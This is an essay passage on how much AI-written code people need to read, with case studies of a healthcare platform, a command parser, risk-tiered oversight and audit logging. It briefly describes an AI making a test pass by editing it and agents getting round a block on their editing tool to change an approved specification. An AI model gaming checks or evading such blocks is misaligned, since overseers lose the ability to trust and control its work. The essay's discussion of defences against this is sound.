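The alignment researcher Jan Leike calls a task "crisp" if its solution is easy to verify and "fuzzy" if it isn't. Programming contests are crisp because an automatic checker marks the answers. Critics of unread code argue that most real software is fuzzy. No specification lists everything people want, and programmers discover many requirements while writing the code. If some records have no date, for example, the programmer has to drop them or guess the dates. The choice may change the result, and the person who asked for the program may never hear about it.

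The critics also argue that repeated correction removes only the errors that a team can see. Suppose researchers are measuring how often an AI lies, using 1,000 transcripts, of which 50 contain a lie. Another AI writes the code that loads and scores them. To save memory, the code skips the 100 longest transcripts, which contain 41 of the lies. The researchers see 9 lies in 900 transcripts, or 1%, when the true rate is 5%. Every test passes because the remaining transcripts load correctly. The researchers are pleased with the result, so they have little reason to investigate. If the bug had made the AI look worse, they would probably have found it within days.

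For this reason, the critics want people to understand the code behind safety research, or at least the parts that most affect its conclusions.

The researchers could test the program without reading its code by planting transcripts with known lies and checking whether it finds them. That would take less time than reading the code, and it would catch bugs that readers miss, as reviewers missed the page-reloading bug in Bun with both versions in front of them. But the test would reveal the length limit only if someone thought to plant a long transcript. A person reading the code would come across the limit without having to suspect it.

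The crux is whether errors surface before they do harm. Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated Alignment is Harder than You Think*, accept that iteration corrects hidden mistakes in most fields, because later research or ordinary use exposes them. They think AI safety is different, since an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. This seems right, but Cherny's approach still seems reasonable for much ordinary software, because when an app crashes, its users complain and Claude fixes it.

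A team can find out which situation it is in by recording when each fault entered the code and when someone noticed it. The record will make the situation look better than it is, because it leaves out faults nobody has noticed yet.

### A healthcare platform whose operator could not read the code

The healthcare software that Ferris and Bonilla studied is a useful test because reading the code was never an option. The platform handled scheduling and payroll and helped with clinical notes. They interviewed its operator twice and examined six months of project records.

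The operator let AI agents write and review the code, but nothing went live without the operator's approval. File permissions prevented the agents from accessing patients' real data. At the end of a session, the agents also proposed lessons, and the operator decided which ones to keep. The main agent reread the project's rules at the start of every session, so one bad lesson could have affected all the later work. For difficult decisions, the operator asked models from several companies the same question without showing any model the others' answers.

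This system developed in response to failures rather than from a design made in advance. When the operator confirmed a failure, the agent fixed it, searched for similar problems elsewhere and, where appropriate, added a test. Ferris and Bonilla compared the resulting checks with four outside security references that nobody had consulted while building them, including the US rules on health data. The checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is impressive for someone without formal training, but any one of the 15 missing items could be enough for an attacker.

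The checks themselves also failed, and often looked fine while doing so.

| What the operator's software reported | What was wrong | What to ask about any check |
|---|---|---|
| The steps of a backup had happened | There might be no usable backup | Does it look at the result that matters? |
| No audit failures | The audit had stopped running | Is there evidence that it ran? |
| A pass rate | The rate left out checks that returned nothing | Do missing results stay visible? |
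| A job had failed | The job was slow but working properly | What can the check do if it is wrong? |

The third problem can inflate the pass rate. If 10 of a system's 100 checks don't run and 88 of the other 90 pass, the report gives a pass rate of 98%, although only 88 of the 100 have passed. The fourth caused the most trouble because the monitor could attempt repairs. It kept "repairing" the slow job, which disrupted the platform.

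This is a single case, described by an operator who helped create the system. Most of the reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots. Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that the platform was secure or that it had fewer faults than ordinary review would have left. The case does show that someone who can't read code can still have real control over it, but they have to understand what each check tests.

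### A parser that its developer rarely reads

In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a professional developer who made the same choice voluntarily. Stannard's parser, ShellSyntaxTree, works out the structure of typed computer commands. The AI assistant Netclaw uses it to decide whether a command matches one its user has already approved, so a parsing mistake could let the assistant run something the user never allowed. Netclaw has thousands of active installations, and Stannard rarely reviews the parser's code.

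Stannard gives several reasons why this works. The parser only describes a command's structure and doesn't judge whether the command is safe. If a command is too complicated to analyse, the parser reports that and stops. It can run through thousands of example commands in under a minute, and every change has to pass all the old examples. Finally, Stannard develops Netclaw too, so new failures turn up within a day or two and become new examples.

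These are good reasons, but they apply more to mistakes than to attacks. The original examples came from commands that AI assistants had run, and an attacker would look for a command unlike any of them. Users may also not notice when Netclaw wrongly approves a command, whereas an unnecessary request for approval annoys them and they may report it. Stannard looks for both kinds of error in trial versions, which helps.

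Stannard doesn't recommend this for most software. Applications that handle personal data, passwords and connections to other systems take much more work to check, and Stannard thinks people should still read most AI-written code.

### Sorting changes by risk

A large organisation has both kinds of software, so it may want different rules for each. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a system for banks and other regulated businesses. It classifies each programming task by whether it affects a function that regulators care about, how close it is to customers, whether people can reverse it, and how sensitive its data is. There are three levels of oversight:

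- For functions such as credit approval, a person approves the plan before the AI writes any code, and approves the result before release.
- For other changes that affect customers, the AI writes and tests the code, and a person approves its release.
- For internal tools, the whole process is automatic, with monitoring afterwards.

If the software can't classify a task with confidence, it is supposed to assign the strictest level. A type of task can move to a lighter level only after at least 20 consecutive releases without problems, and only if compliance staff approve. A single anomaly moves it back up immediately.

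Kang estimates that this would preserve about 91% of the speed of unsupervised AI coding. The figure comes from assumptions about how many tasks fall into each level and how much each level slows them down, and no company has tested it.

The published rules also have gaps. Reversibility counts only for changes that affect customers indirectly, so an internal script that permanently deletes old backups could run without anyone's approval. An internal program that connects directly to credit approval gets the strictest oversight, but a customer-facing program with the same connection gets only the middle level, because the customer-facing check comes first. Both gaps are easy to fix once found, so a bank that adopts such a system should test the sorting rules as thoroughly as it tests the code.

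### Where to spend scarce attention

When deciding which code people should read, it is better to start with the consequences of an error than with the number of lines. If a program miscalculates interest, the bank can recalculate it and refund its customers, but nobody can make medical records private again after a program has published them.

Whether people can undo a mistake also depends on how soon they notice it. Suppose a company keeps backups for 30 days, and a fault slowly corrupts its customer records. The company can restore a clean copy if someone notices after 10 days, but after 45 days every remaining backup contains the damage. The company could read more code, but it might do better to keep some backups for a year.

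People should also focus on code for which the available checks are weak. A check is strong if it measures the result that matters and doesn't depend on the AI that wrote the code. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that when an AI writes both a program and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. People then have to check whether the tests capture what they wanted, which may take as much effort as checking the code.

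Looking at results is often easier than reading code. In *how i handle automated programming*, a developer describes checking complex features without reviewing their code. Claude writes a script that runs the real code on example inputs and produces a log that a person can read from top to bottom. This works if the examples include the cases that go wrong and a person would recognise a wrong result. It would not have helped the researchers with the missing transcripts unless the log also listed what the program had skipped.

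Reading time is usually best spent on the trusted base. In the time it takes to read a 1,000-line mediator, a person could read only 0.1% of the million-line program it confines.

| Code | Can people undo the harm? | How good are the checks? | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of a web page | Yes | Good, because faults are visible | Try the page |
| Stannard's parser | Not always, if Netclaw runs a harmful command | Good for familiar commands | Add examples, including hostile ones |
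| A change to the structure of a customer database | Only from a backup | Fair | Approve the change and practise restoring the backup |
| Scoring code for a safety experiment | Perhaps not, if it leads to the release of a dangerous AI | Weak | Read the code and plant known cases |
| A mediator for payments | Often not | Potentially very good, with a proof | Read the code and the specification |

### Who may change the rules

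All of this assumes that the checks stay as people left them. Suppose an AI writes a prepaid-card program that fails a test because it lets the balance fall to −5. The AI can make the test pass by correcting the program or by editing the test to allow −5. If the AI can edit the tests, the specification or the mediator, none of them really constrains it.

The basic defence is to separate permissions. The AI's account can change the program but can only read the tests and the specification. A different machine, which the AI can't log in to, fetches the protected copies and runs the checks. The server that stores the files has to enforce these permissions. In Philipp's project, a block on the agents' editing tool didn't stop them from changing an approved specification with a typed command. Kang adds that an agent that writes code should not be able to approve the code's release.

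Many companies already require someone other than the author to approve a code change. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* points out that traditional controls assume that people perform every step. If an engineer asks Claude for a change and then approves it, the company has followed its rule, but only one person has looked at the change. The company may want a second person to review important code.

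An AI still needs a way to suggest changes to the rules, because writing a program often reveals mistakes in its specification. People can let the AI propose changes while keeping the power to decide whether to accept them. Changes that only make a specification stricter need less scrutiny, because they can't let in a program that the old specification would have rejected.

A tool can sometimes prove that a change is of this kind. Let P be what the old specification assumes about the input and R what it requires of the result, and let P′ and R′ be the new versions. The new specification is at least as strict if

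P ⇒ P′, and for every input that satisfies P, R′ ⇒ R

Adding an assumption to a specification can weaken it, even though it looks like an extra rule. Take a program that returns the largest number in a list. Adding "the result must be in the list" to R, the requirements on the result, makes the specification stricter. Adding "assume the list has no negative numbers" to P, the assumptions about the input, makes it weaker, because the program may then return anything for [−5, −3]. People should approve changes that weaken the specification themselves, ideally after a tool has shown them an example of what the new version would allow. A stricter specification can also be wrong, for instance by demanding something nobody wants, but the old requirements still apply.

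Tests are simpler, because adding one while keeping all the old ones never allows a program that failed before to pass, though deleting or editing one might. People can also turn a decision they keep making into a fixed check. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* gives the example of rejecting any database change that deletes a column, such as the one holding customers' phone numbers, without a step to carry over its data. Reviewers then don't have to remember the rule, as long as nobody quietly removes the check.

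Human approval can become a formality. Someone who approves 50 specification changes in ten minutes has spent an average of 12 seconds on each. Kang suggests tracking how long reviewers take and how often they ask for revisions. The permission settings also need protection, because anyone who can change them can change everything else. A company could require two people to approve any change to those settings.

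For each release, a company can store the request, the versions of the code and specification, the results of the checks, and the name of the person who approved the release, so that people can later find out what happened. Kang recommends storage that allows new entries but no edits, with a cryptographic link between entries. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the link to the next. Someone who controls the whole store could still rewrite every later entry to match, so the company should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else. These records still can't prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it.

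### What laboratories do and who is responsible

AI companies already rely heavily on AI reviewers. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic runs its own on nearly every pull request, and that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The increase suggests that many changes had been getting only a quick look, but the figures don't measure how many of the comments were right or how many faults the reviewer missed.

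InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of its code. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The team says it still lacks one of the controls it wants. Members of the team said in an interview published by the developer and blogger Willison in July 2026 that they still review critical changes by hand but increasingly leave the outer layers to automated review. OpenAI's team with the million-line product went further and handed almost all review to agents. These are the companies' own accounts, and both sell coding agents.

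The law generally holds the organisation responsible, whoever or whatever wrote the code. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for certain harms caused by defects, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A company therefore can't avoid liability on the grounds that an AI wrote the faulty code and nobody read it.

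Some regulated industries have stricter rules. According to Kang's summary, the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy requires human participation or oversight when banks use AI for functions such as opening accounts and approving credit or transfers. Kang thinks the same concern applies when an AI writes the ordinary software that performs these functions. This reading is reasonable, but no regulator has confirmed it. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires safeguards for electronic health information, and it applied to the operator's healthcare platform even though the operator couldn't read the code.

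These rules let a company decide how to make its software safe, without requiring it to read every line. Liability gives the company a financial reason to do this well, but that incentive is weakest for the harms that most need prevention, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.
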